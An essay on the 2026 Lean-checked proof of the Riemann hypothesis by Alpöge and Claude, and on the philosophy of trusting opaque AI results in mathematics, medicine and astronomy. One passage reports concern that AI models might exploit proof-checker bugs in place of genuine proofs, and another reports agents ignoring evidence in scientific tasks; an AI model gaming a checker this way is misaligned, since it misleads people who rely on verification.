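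Reports differ on how many lines of code the proof contained. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives 17 million. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives 17.4 million in one place and 14.7 million in another, and quotes an Anthropic researcher's figure of about 15 million. The most likely explanation is that some counts include blank lines and others don't. Jay reports that a later, shorter version of the proof has 76,000 lines of code, 95,000 with comments and 113,000 in total.

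The Lean code filled 175,187 files, only one of which contained any comments, and nobody was going to read it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought it was probably more Lean code than humans had ever written.

### What a Lean check establishes

Lean turns a proof into steps so small that a fixed rule of logic justifies each one, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks each step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, warns that AI-written code needs some tests before people rely on "it's checked in Lean", which they often take to settle everything. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied four criteria from that post to Alpöge's code.

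They started with the statement. Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis: every complex number *s* for which ζ(*s*) = 0 has real part ½, unless *s* is a trivial zero or 1. The definition excludes 1 because the function has no finite value there. Only a person can confirm that this is what Riemann meant. If an error in the definition of ζ stopped it from ever being zero, the theorem would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a proof of it.

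Experts had vetted Mathlib's definition long before the proof appeared, but the release included its own statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause and finds that two of those about *L*-functions depend on a strict inequality. If "greater than" became "greater than or equal to", those two statements would cover zeros with a real part of 0, and so would be false.

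The other three criteria are work for computers:

- **The code compiles.** Lean must process every file without errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement.
- **The code proves the right statement.** A programmer could redefine a symbol so that a famous theorem becomes trivial, or slip in an extra assumption. Community members therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also listed the assumptions behind the proof, and found only Lean's three standard axioms.
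- **Other checkers accept the proof.** A kernel is software and may have bugs, so people export the raw proof and run it through kernels that other programmers have written in other languages.

The last of these had become more pressing during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this unasked, but he had just built con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. It accepted the 1.47 million declarations in Alpöge's proof in a little over three minutes. An older independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file late that evening but had finished by the following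 afternoon, when the communities certified that the statement and proof were correct.

These checks are far stronger than ordinary refereeing. The one that still depends on human attention is the shortest, but it is easy to neglect. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon, about 38 of the 290 results with code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

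### A condition that is always true

Nielsen, a critic of the Riemann proof, noticed that it seemed to rely on a condition with a geometrical name, but the code defined that condition as "True", so anything would satisfy it. He concluded that the code proved only that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself.

Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the whole archive to find out, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. Nielsen was right that the theorem's dependencies include the trivial condition. Schiller traced all 1,478,219 definitions and results that the theorem depends on. The proof creates a certificate that the condition holds and passes it to later steps, but Schiller found no step that uses the certificate's contents.

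Schiller did not trace everything that Nielsen had objected to, but his main reply, which is about logic, covers the other objections too. A pointless step in a derivation cannot make the conclusion wrong if every step follows the rules. If someone proves that 5 = 2 + 3 and adds a note to the proof stating that true things are true, the note contributes nothing, but the sum is still right.

Nielsen's mistake is natural. The author of a human proof normally needs every condition they state, so a reader who finds an empty one has good reason to suspect that the argument has failed. A reader of machine-written code can't assume this. The kernel verifies all 17 million lines, but it doesn't show which parts contain the idea. According to Jay, volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of it. The rest built tools, many of them well-established theories that nobody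 had yet put into Lean.

### What mathematicians understood by early December

On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported that nobody yet understood the many steps of the proof. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told the magazine that mathematics, like the rest of science, is about the question "why?" and that the code "doesn't answer it at all". He also found nonsensical statements in Alpöge's four-page note.

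By that night *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the code, had divided the argument into fourteen components. Most of the difficulty is in a single estimate, an upper bound on a weighted count of primes. Number theorists already know how to use such a bound to locate the zeros.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), written with the help of three AI systems, is a guide to the proof in the language of classical number theory. It had grown to 265 pages by 22 November. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, but reduces the estimate to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten Lean proof in a compact edition of 76,000 lines and a readable one of 300,000.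 Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by deleting unused code, but could remove at most 8%.

*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) appeared at the end of the month and runs to nearly 700 pages. Liu follows Sernau's arrangement of the argument but relies only on published mathematics, never on the Lean code. He used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for drafting, reasoning and checking. By early December specialists had had only days to examine the written proof, so for now the Lean proof is much better evidence that the theorem is true.

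Liu's introduction does make it possible to see roughly why the proof works. The argument builds a large space of highly symmetrical functions and bounds a determinant, a number that measures the volume spanned by a set of vectors, from above and from below. Taking logarithms, dividing by the number of dimensions and leaving out some minor terms, the two bounds combine to give:

*A* − 3*L* ≤ *A* − *mR* + *L*, and therefore *R* ≤ 4*L*/*m*

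Here *R* measures how far a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value, *A* is a large term that appears in both bounds and cancels, and *L* is an error term. The number *m* is the length of a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a symmetrical function from one setting to another. Each link subtracts *R* from the upper bound once more, so a longer chain forces *R* to be smaller. For primes up to *x* the chain has about √*x* links, so the scaled excess shrinks roughly as 1/√*x*. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would produce larger excesses than that.

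Someone who has followed this much can work out that if the chain had only the fourth root of *x* links and the error term stayed the same, the argument would rule out only zeros with a real part above ¾. It is harder to explain why a chain longer than √*x* can't prove more. The zeta function is known to have zeros on the line itself, so some other part of the estimate must get worse as the chain grows. Someone who understood the proof properly could identify that part and explain what happens there.

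Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, shows how far the short accounts had got by 2 December. She gives a brief derivation of the hypothesis but says she does not derive the arithmetic bound it depends on. This gap is in the same area as Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians had crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

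Mathematicians also extended the method almost at once. On 29 November Liu and the AI company AxiomMath separately released proofs of a similar result for two further families of zeta functions, both using the same strategy with determinants and theta lifts. Applying an idea to a new case is normally good evidence of understanding it, but the evidence is weaker here because AI systems may have done much of the work, and the preprints do not show how much their human authors could have done unaided.

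So by early December the theorem had been verified, and specialists had begun to understand it. They understood the strategy, and some could probably explain why the chain has the length it does, but there was little sign that anyone could explain the central estimate from start to finish without a machine.

### A human proof that nobody had verified

A second proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared within hours of Alpöge's, and its position was almost the opposite. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, uploaded a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, and described it as entirely human work. Vakil had hoped to give Masullo a year to polish it. Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad had been studying the manuscript closely for months and that it was "so far looking good".

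Vakil called it a proposed proof and asked people to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps. Quanta Magazine reported that many number theorists were withholding judgement because an earlier proof that Masullo had worked on had not held up. The published manuscript was a draft under review. Its author can presumably explain every page, but that explanation will be of little use if the proof turns out to be wrong, as Kempe's did.

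People have usually understood a proof before formalising it. In September 2026, for example, an Anthropic model produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the model followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's argument, which number theorists had been teaching one another for three decades.

The order of proof and understanding was less clear for Peter Scholze, who had "small lingering doubts" about a proof of his own and asked for help. Slides from the organisation behind Lean (2026) describe how Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it. Scholze compared Lean to an assistant for finding one's way through a jungle. This gives some reason to think that a formal proof can be a starting point for understanding, although the proof Commelin's team worked on had a human author who could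 explain what he had been trying to do.

### Is a checked derivation a proof?

On the formal view, a proof is a derivation that follows the rules, whether or not anyone understands it. Nielsen had written that a kernel checks how a proof is assembled but not whether the argument holds. Schiller answers that in a formal proof these are the same thing.

The Riemann case supports this in one important respect, because other people can already use the result. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, and mathematicians knew that it would never give a wrong answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. The proof removed that condition on 20 November. People can rely on the test without knowing what a theta lift is. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, so he would presumably see this use as a large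 part of what a proof is for.

The formal view is less useful for explaining what makes one proof better than another. Alpöge's code and Sernau's prove the same five theorems from the same axioms, so on the formal view they are equally proofs. Mathematicians clearly prefer the shorter one, mainly because they are more likely to learn something from it. The people who build formal libraries also want more than checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help but warn that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

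The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should ask more of a proof. In their view, proofs have been able to justify mathematical beliefs because mathematicians can understand the ideas in them, discuss them and pass them on. A proof also gives its reader a reason to believe the theorem without relying on testimony. Mathematicians trust one another's results all the time, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone.

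This describes what was missing on 21 November. A number theorist who believed the Riemann hypothesis that day believed it because of Sutherland's table and the communities' certificate. She could have relied less on other people by downloading the proof and running the checkers on a computer with enough memory, but she would then have been trusting the software, and she still would not have seen any reason why the zeros lie on the line. Tymoczko's point about Appel and Haken's program applies even more strongly here, because Appel and Haken at least understood the strategy their computer was carrying out.

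It is harder to accept that intelligibility is part of what makes something a proof. If it were, the Riemann hypothesis would have been unproved on 21 November and become proved later, once enough people understood enough of the argument, even though no step in it had changed. It is also unclear how many people would have to understand it. Very few can follow the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and perhaps no one person will ever understand all of this one. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that intelligibility comes in degrees and belongs to a community. That is plausible, but it makes intelligibility look more like a measure of how good a proof is than a condition for being one.

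De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians sometimes mistake a flawed argument for a proof, and that over centuries they have developed ways to catch such errors. Still, Kempe's flawed argument was intelligible and widely shared for eleven years. If we have to choose a word, it seems better to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem and that people do not yet understand the proof. This wording keeps everything De Toffoli and Duede insist on, without implying that the primality test is still in doubt.

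### From a first proof to the textbooks

Tao avoids the question of definition by asking what mathematicians want when they try to solve a problem. He starts with the obvious goal, to solve as many problems as possible, and adds to it each time he finds a way to meet the goal and still be dissatisfied. He ends up with five stages:

1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
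4. The community digests and accepts it, and uses it in other work.
5. The result enters the standard theory of its field, in its natural generality and with the right proof instead of the first one.

In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others, because nobody could solve a hard problem without developing ideas that other people could learn. AI can move the first two stages far ahead of the rest. Tao expects proofs to pile up wherever human attention is scarce, and calls the result "proof indigestion".

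The Riemann proof fits this sequence closely. Verification took about a day. Two weeks later the third stage was well under way and the fourth had barely started. The stages can also overlap. Sernau's version is both a new proof and a step towards explaining the old one, and Liu and AxiomMath were applying the method before specialists had checked a complete account of it.

Tao thinks AI models will get better at writing the explanations that might clear the backlog, but at present he finds that they often dwell on trivialities and rush past the new ideas, or even obscure them. For example, when Alpöge looked at the first theorem in Claude's 250,000 pages, he found an explanation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

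Tao's more surprising claim is that an explanation can be too polished. When a person writes up a proof, the parts that gave them trouble tend to show, perhaps through an apology, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation, or a paragraph that has obviously been rewritten several times. These signs show readers where to slow down. If an AI system removes them, the hard steps look just like the routine ones, and the text becomes hard to learn from even though it is easy to read. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought out more of them.

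Tao is drawing on experience rather than an experiment, and plenty of students have presumably given up on a difficult paper without learning anything. But his argument identifies something that a good AI-written account of the Riemann proof might lack. Authors can also help readers by describing their insights and false starts, and Tao notes that current AI systems reveal little about how they reached a solution. Alpöge can describe his own part in the search and has promised to write the proof up properly, but he will first have to work out for himself what was difficult about the steps where Claude went ahead of him.

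## Is a good track record enough reason to rely on an answer nobody can explain?

Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so people can believe the result without trusting Claude or knowing how it found the proof. Few answers outside mathematics come with a check like that. When a neural network predicts that a patient has a tumour, a doctor may have to act before anyone can find out whether the prediction is right. Often the main reason to believe it is that the network has usually been right before.

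Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record justifies believing and acting on an answer that nobody can explain. Whether understanding is worth having for its own sake is a separate question.

### Why reliability might be enough

People trusted their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work. Reliabilism, a theory of justification associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, explains why this was reasonable. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called it computational reliabilism. Durán extends it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025). On this account, a researcher is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm produces true outputs most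 of the time.

Durán does not equate reliability with a track record. Reliability is an algorithm's propensity to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A record is only part of the evidence for it. Durán groups the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types:

- technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates, tests on unusual data and the past success of the methods used
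- scientific practice, such as whether the algorithm draws on accepted theory and whether people who know the subject helped to design it
- social scrutiny, such as debate and replication by other groups

He compares this to biologists' trust in a microscope. Its makers relied on the laws of optics, trained observers use it, and other scientists can accept or reject what those observers report.

Durán's example of an algorithm that fails the test is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos. Given one photo of each kind, the network ranked the criminal's higher about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so the original network had presumably found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still thinks the network's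 output doesn't justify calling anyone a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to facial features such as the distance between the eyes.

Most people will agree with his verdict, but it is harder to explain how a reliabilist can reach it. If the lack of a theory disqualifies the network however well it performs, then justification requires some understanding of the subject after all. It seems better to treat a theory as evidence about how far the network's past accuracy will carry over to new cases. Without one, nobody has reason to expect that whatever separated these photos would separate photos from another city.

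Medicine provides the best examples for people who think reliability is enough. The philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, while treatments with good explanations have often failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when people know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

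London draws a similar lesson from the pneumonia case. He thinks the danger was in using the model for a decision that nobody had tested it on, and that its ranking of patients with asthma was not a flaw in itself. He wants regulators to limit each AI system to the tasks it has been shown to do well, as they approve drugs for particular conditions, and he wants trials that compare the system with existing care.

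Those trials are essential to the comparison with aspirin. A drug trial shows what happens when doctors give the drug to people, whereas a test on old records shows only how often a model's predictions were right. The pneumonia network had passed only a test on old records. London's argument therefore gives strong support to AI systems that have been through trials, but much less to those with only good accuracy scores.

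Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that designers should take this preference into account. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, cites evidence that doctors decline to use diagnostic aids that give no reasons, even when the aids reduce errors. A system can't help patients if doctors won't use it, however accurate it is. But doctors' reluctance doesn't show that they would be wrong to rely on a well-tested black box.

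### Depending on a network and depending on an expert

Few patients could follow their surgeon's reasoning in full, but they can reasonably rely on it. *AI and the expert* suggests judging opaque AI by the same standard. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen calls reliance on such AI blind, and thinks it differs in an important way from reliance on a person. Scientists can trust a colleague's work because the colleague is responsible for it. An AI system can't take responsibility for anything, and perhaps nobody knows everything a network picked up in training.

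Ortmann (2025) replies in *Of opaque oracles* that scientists who use AlphaFold2 need evidence that it is reliable for the task at hand, and need to be able to trust the researchers who gathered that evidence. They don't need to trust AlphaFold2 itself as they would trust a colleague. Scientists have always depended on other people's tests, so Ortmann sees no new kind of problem.

This argument is convincing where good tests exist. A chemist working on the coronavirus protein described earlier can use AlphaFold 3 with some confidence because it did well in tests on that protein. Someone studying mutations, which often don't change the model's predictions, can't rely on those results, even if the people who produced them are trustworthy.

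The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that the reliability of deep learning can't be reduced to the reliability of instruments or experts. Optics gives biologists a reason to expect a microscope to work on a specimen unlike any they have seen, but no widely accepted theory explains when a deep neural network will do well on new cases. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high accuracy doesn't make a system a genuine expert. Neither argument rules out relying on a network, but they suggest that people need to test it more widely than they would test a microscope, because they have less theory for predicting how it will do on untested cases.

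### Where a track record runs out

Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity to describe simulations with more steps than anyone could inspect. Ratti sets out Humphreys's stricter notion of essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone if no being of their kind could know everything about the process that matters to whether its results are justified. No human could follow all the arithmetic inside a large network, for example. Humphreys thought people might lose their central place in science because such systems form representations that people can't translate into their own terms.

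He was nevertheless prepared to use them. In a passage that Creel quotes, Humphreys wrote that where opacity is unavoidable, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" and improve models by trial and error. Creel thinks this gives up too early, because a system can be transparent in some ways and not others. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- functional transparency, which is knowing what algorithm the system follows
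- structural transparency, which is knowing how its code carries out the algorithm
- run transparency, which is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data

Climate models often lack functional transparency because programmers have patched them with fixes that have no basis in the theory. Scientists may know such a model's overall design but not exactly what it computes. They could still inspect a particular run and discover that someone had entered the wrong data.

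Creel wants transparency mainly because scientists need it to explain things and to find errors. Her example of the Large Hadron Collider shows why a good record can't replace transparency. The collider's detectors register about 600 million collisions a second, and physicists keep about 100 of them. Some have considered using neural networks to choose which ones to keep. If a network threw away a kind of collision that nobody had seen before, the data would be gone and nobody could count the mistake. The network could therefore have an excellent record for years while discarding the most important events.

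Even when people can count every mistake, a track record is good evidence only about similar cases. If a system has handled 1,000 cases without an error, statisticians can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but only for new cases drawn from the same population. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs agreed with the judgement of local doctors. The disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, but its American record couldn't show whether its recommendations were right in those countries.

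An overall success rate can also hide failures within a single population. Suppose a network misdiagnoses every patient with a rare condition, which affects 2 in every 100 patients, and diagnoses everyone else correctly. Its accuracy is 98% overall and zero for patients with that condition. A doctor who doesn't know what the network responds to may be unable to tell whether her patient is one of those it misdiagnoses.

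Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor in a similar position doesn't know that the diagnosis is correct, even if it is. They assume that people know something only if their belief could not easily have been false. From the doctor's point of view, the diagnosis could easily have been wrong, despite the evidence that the system is reliable. Zakharova reaches almost the opposite conclusion about AlphaFold. She counts its predictions as scientific knowledge, whether or not any individual knows them to be true, because the scientific community has successfully built them into its work.

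These views are easier to reconcile when someone has to decide what to do. A doctor whose own diagnoses are right 90% of the time should probably follow a system that is right 98% of the time, whether or not the result counts as knowledge. Schmidt and colleagues' argument gives her more reason to watch for signs that a patient is unusual than to ignore the system.

Another argument is that a model's success is itself evidence that it has captured something about the world. Some philosophers of science say that it would be a miracle if our best theories predicted so well without being at least roughly true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* concludes that if this reasoning works for theories, it also works for systems such as AlphaFold2. The network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly without finding Newton's law shows why this reasoning needs to be applied with care.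 Success is much better evidence when it extends to cases unlike those in the training data.

### Networks that only suggest ideas

Whether opacity matters may depend on what scientists do with the output. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. In Duede's view, opacity is a problem if scientists present a network's output as a finding, but harmless if the output only suggests an idea that they then establish in another way.

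His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from its algebraic description. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then found that three inputs contributed most to its accuracy. From these they defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. Their first conjecture was false, but they proved a corrected version. Nobody has to know how the network worked, or even how accurate it was, to accept the theorem.

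This is probably the safest way to use an opaque system, but it has limits. If a network tends to suggest ideas that resemble familiar ones, testing those suggestions won't reveal the ideas it left out. The approach also requires an independent test that is practical to carry out. Duede mentions protein structure prediction as a case where scientists treat the output itself as the finding. He wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet established a reason to believe such outputs, beyond past accuracy, that didn't depend on the network's internal logic. Durán's indicators are an attempt to provide one.

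Emily Sullivan's work on understanding offers a way to judge these harder cases. She argues that the obstacle to learning about the world from a model is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, and that complexity is not in itself an obstacle. Her point also applies to reliance. If Wu and Zhang had replaced their network with a short equation using the same facial measurements, anyone could have followed the calculation, but there would have been no better reason to believe the result.

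### Black boxes and black holes

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply this to astronomy. They start with an easy case. 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, and researchers trained a classifier on the volunteers' results, which found 2,487 more. Astronomers already knew what an asteroid trail looks like, so there was little link uncertainty, and Doboszewski and Elder see no need to understand how the classifier works internally.

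The numbers support them, but the classifier was not reliable by itself. Scientists confirmed only 1,701 of the new trails, so nearly a third of what it found did not make the final list. People can rely on the list because scientists checked the candidates, so the case is more like Duede's knots than a doctor acting on a diagnosis.

Nobody can check an image of a black hole by taking a closer look. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but they pick up so little of the signal that many very different images would fit the data. Algorithms fill the gaps by assuming, for example, that the image is fairly smooth. The telescope's scientists therefore used several algorithms and trusted only the features on which they agreed. A ring appeared consistently, but bright spots on it moved depending on the method, so the scientists treated the spots as artefacts.

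Machine learning is attractive here mainly because it is fast. The telescope collects data faster than scientists can analyse them, and an image published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for relying on an opaque method:

- Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of the biases that its assumptions may introduce.
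- They test it in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- Its results agree with those of independent methods.

When researchers go beyond what they have already explored, they need a method's results to agree with those of independent methods. To monitor a familiar black hole at a familiar resolution, they can rely on a single method that meets the other conditions, but they should still compare it with others if it shows something surprising.

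An example from cosmology shows why the range of training data matters. A network learned to use the properties of a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10%. Its excellent record was limited to simulations built by one group of programmers, and it failed when researchers gave it galaxies from a different set of simulations.

A method called PRIMO has a related problem. It learned patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and used them to produce a much sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, filling in details too fine for the telescope to resolve. Doboszewski and Elder think nobody should rely on those details, because no independent method can confirm them. Even the parts that match earlier images provide less support than they seem to, because the simulations used a mass estimate based partly on the earlier results.

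Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that each method produces a certain false feature one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will produce it only one time in a hundred. If one method is built on the other's assumptions, both could produce it nearly one time in ten, and their agreement would be very little evidence that the feature is real.

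PRIMO's calculations are fairly easy to follow, and it is not a neural network. The more serious gap in understanding is in the physics. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, none of the simulations satisfies all eleven constraints that scientists derived from observation. The scientists can't tell whether the models, the numerical methods or the measurements are at fault. An imaging method trained on these simulations could inherit their faults, and making the method more transparent would not correct them.

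Doboszewski and Elder conclude that researchers who meet their conditions have little reason to insist on explainable methods. That seems right for black hole images, where a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. But the conditions also require scientists to keep the older, slower methods working. If networks replaced those methods completely, scientists might have nothing independent to compare the networks with.

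### Right answers from careless reasoning

It is hard to examine how a network reaches an image or a diagnosis, but AI agents built on language models can write out their reasoning as they work. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used this written reasoning to study how agents reason separately from the results they produce. They ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required following a procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions were dissolved in a sample.

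The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of the runs. It labelled steps as stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence, making a judgement, updating a belief or committing to a conclusion, and it had to support each label with a quotation. It also marked the connections between steps, so a measurement the agent never used would appear as evidence with no link to a later step. In a check of 25 runs, human experts agreed with the model's annotations 95.7% of the time and with each other's 92.6%.

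| What the agent did | Share of annotated runs |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Used several independent tests on one hypothesis | 7% |

The agents ignored evidence most often on the tasks they were best at. They did so in 82% of runs on procedural tasks and 60% of runs on tasks that depended on forming and testing hypotheses. The leading agents came close to perfect scores on the easier versions of the procedural tasks. On the hypothesis tasks, an agent's chance of succeeding four times out of four fell below 10%.

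Changing the software that organised the agents' work made little difference. The software accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the models' reasoning ability. All three models were well behind the best ones by the end of 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. An agent may also use a measurement without mentioning it, which would make its written reasoning look worse than the process behind it.

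Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process behind such results can't justify them, and that tests of outcomes alone can't detect the problem. A reliabilist can dispute both conclusions. An agent that nearly always runs a simulation correctly is reliable at running simulations, however careless its notes look, and an experienced chemist doing a routine procedure may not stop to reason about every reading either. Testing outcomes also revealed the agents' unreliability on the harder tasks as soon as the researchers repeated them.

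The study does more to weaken the assumption that a record on one kind of task carries over to another. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem. Any run is an example of many processes at once, such as "this agent doing chemistry" and "this agent following a known procedure", and each has its own success rate. A laboratory that had seen an agent succeed at hundreds of simulations might describe them all as "doing science" and then give it an unknown sample to identify, a task at which its success rate may be lower.

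The laboratory could have seen warning signs in the agents' written reasoning before the failures began. The agents reasoned in much the same way whether or not the task required them to weigh evidence, so there was little reason to expect their success to carry over. Computational reliabilism can take this into account, because Durán already treats poor scientific practice as a sign of unreliability. But to use such signs, a laboratory has to look at how an agent reached its answers, as well as how often they were right.

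## What is lost if the answers are right but nobody understands them?

Much of the worry about opaque systems is about mistakes. Assuming that a system makes no mistakes helps us find out whether anything else is at stake. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that gives a correct answer to any question, such as a vaccine against a new virus or the structure of a protein that nobody has imaged. It gives no reasons, and people may be unable to work them out. Heidari and Mohseni think that most of us would use its answers and that we should.

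Their own argument assumes only that AI is better than human researchers at the core tasks of science, so the AI could still make mistakes. A perfect oracle is a harder test for anyone who values understanding, because it makes no mistakes and people therefore don't need to understand its answers to catch errors.

### Would an archive of right answers be progress?

Suppose scientists fill an archive with the oracle's answers. Whether science has advanced depends on what scientific progress is. In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argues that it is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. He defends a similar view in a later book, *Knowing Science*. According to Jhun's (2025) review, the book makes acquiring knowledge the function of science and treats science as necessarily social. For example, everyone in a crowd may know that the emperor has no clothes while the crowd as a whole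 does not know it. On Bird's view, then, the archive is progress if the community takes up its answers as shared knowledge, even if nobody can explain them.

Dellsén argues in *Scientific Progress* (2016) that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. He thinks people can gain knowledge without making scientific progress, if what they learn doesn't help anyone explain or predict anything. One of his examples is a real correlation between births outside Berlin's hospitals and the number of storks around the city. Another is a long, accurate list of when inexperienced observers saw a seagull near New York, with no record of where they were or how many were looking.

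Dellsén also describes progress without new knowledge. In 1905 Albert Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, small particles in a liquid should visibly jiggle. Physicists still disputed that theory of heat, and Einstein wrote that he knew too little about Brownian motion to say whether it was the movement he had predicted. Dellsén concludes that Einstein had explained a real phenomenon before he knew that the theory was true or that the phenomenon existed.

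A defender of Bird could say Einstein learned that the theory would explain the motion if the theory were true and the motion real. Dellsén replies that a medieval scholar with a false theory of why goat's blood splits diamonds could have learned the same kind of conditional. Goat's blood doesn't split diamonds, and Bird himself denies that this would be progress. *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?* defends Bird and argues that Dellsén's criticisms fail.

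The stork example does not settle whether the oracle's archive would be progress, because the archive would contain cures. Dellsén's definition also counts prediction as a partial form of understanding. In his later chapter, *The Noetic Approach*, understanding something means grasping an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. Someone who learns that a drug cures a disease has learned a little about what recovery depends on. So an archive of unexplained cures would be some progress on Dellsén's view too, but only if it were public, because he does not count results that a company keeps secret.

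Heidari and Mohseni draw a harsher conclusion from Dellsén's earlier work, that unexplained findings are only potential progress until people can explain, criticise and build on them. That seems right for a machine-checked theorem that nobody can use, but too harsh for a drug that doctors can use to predict who will recover.

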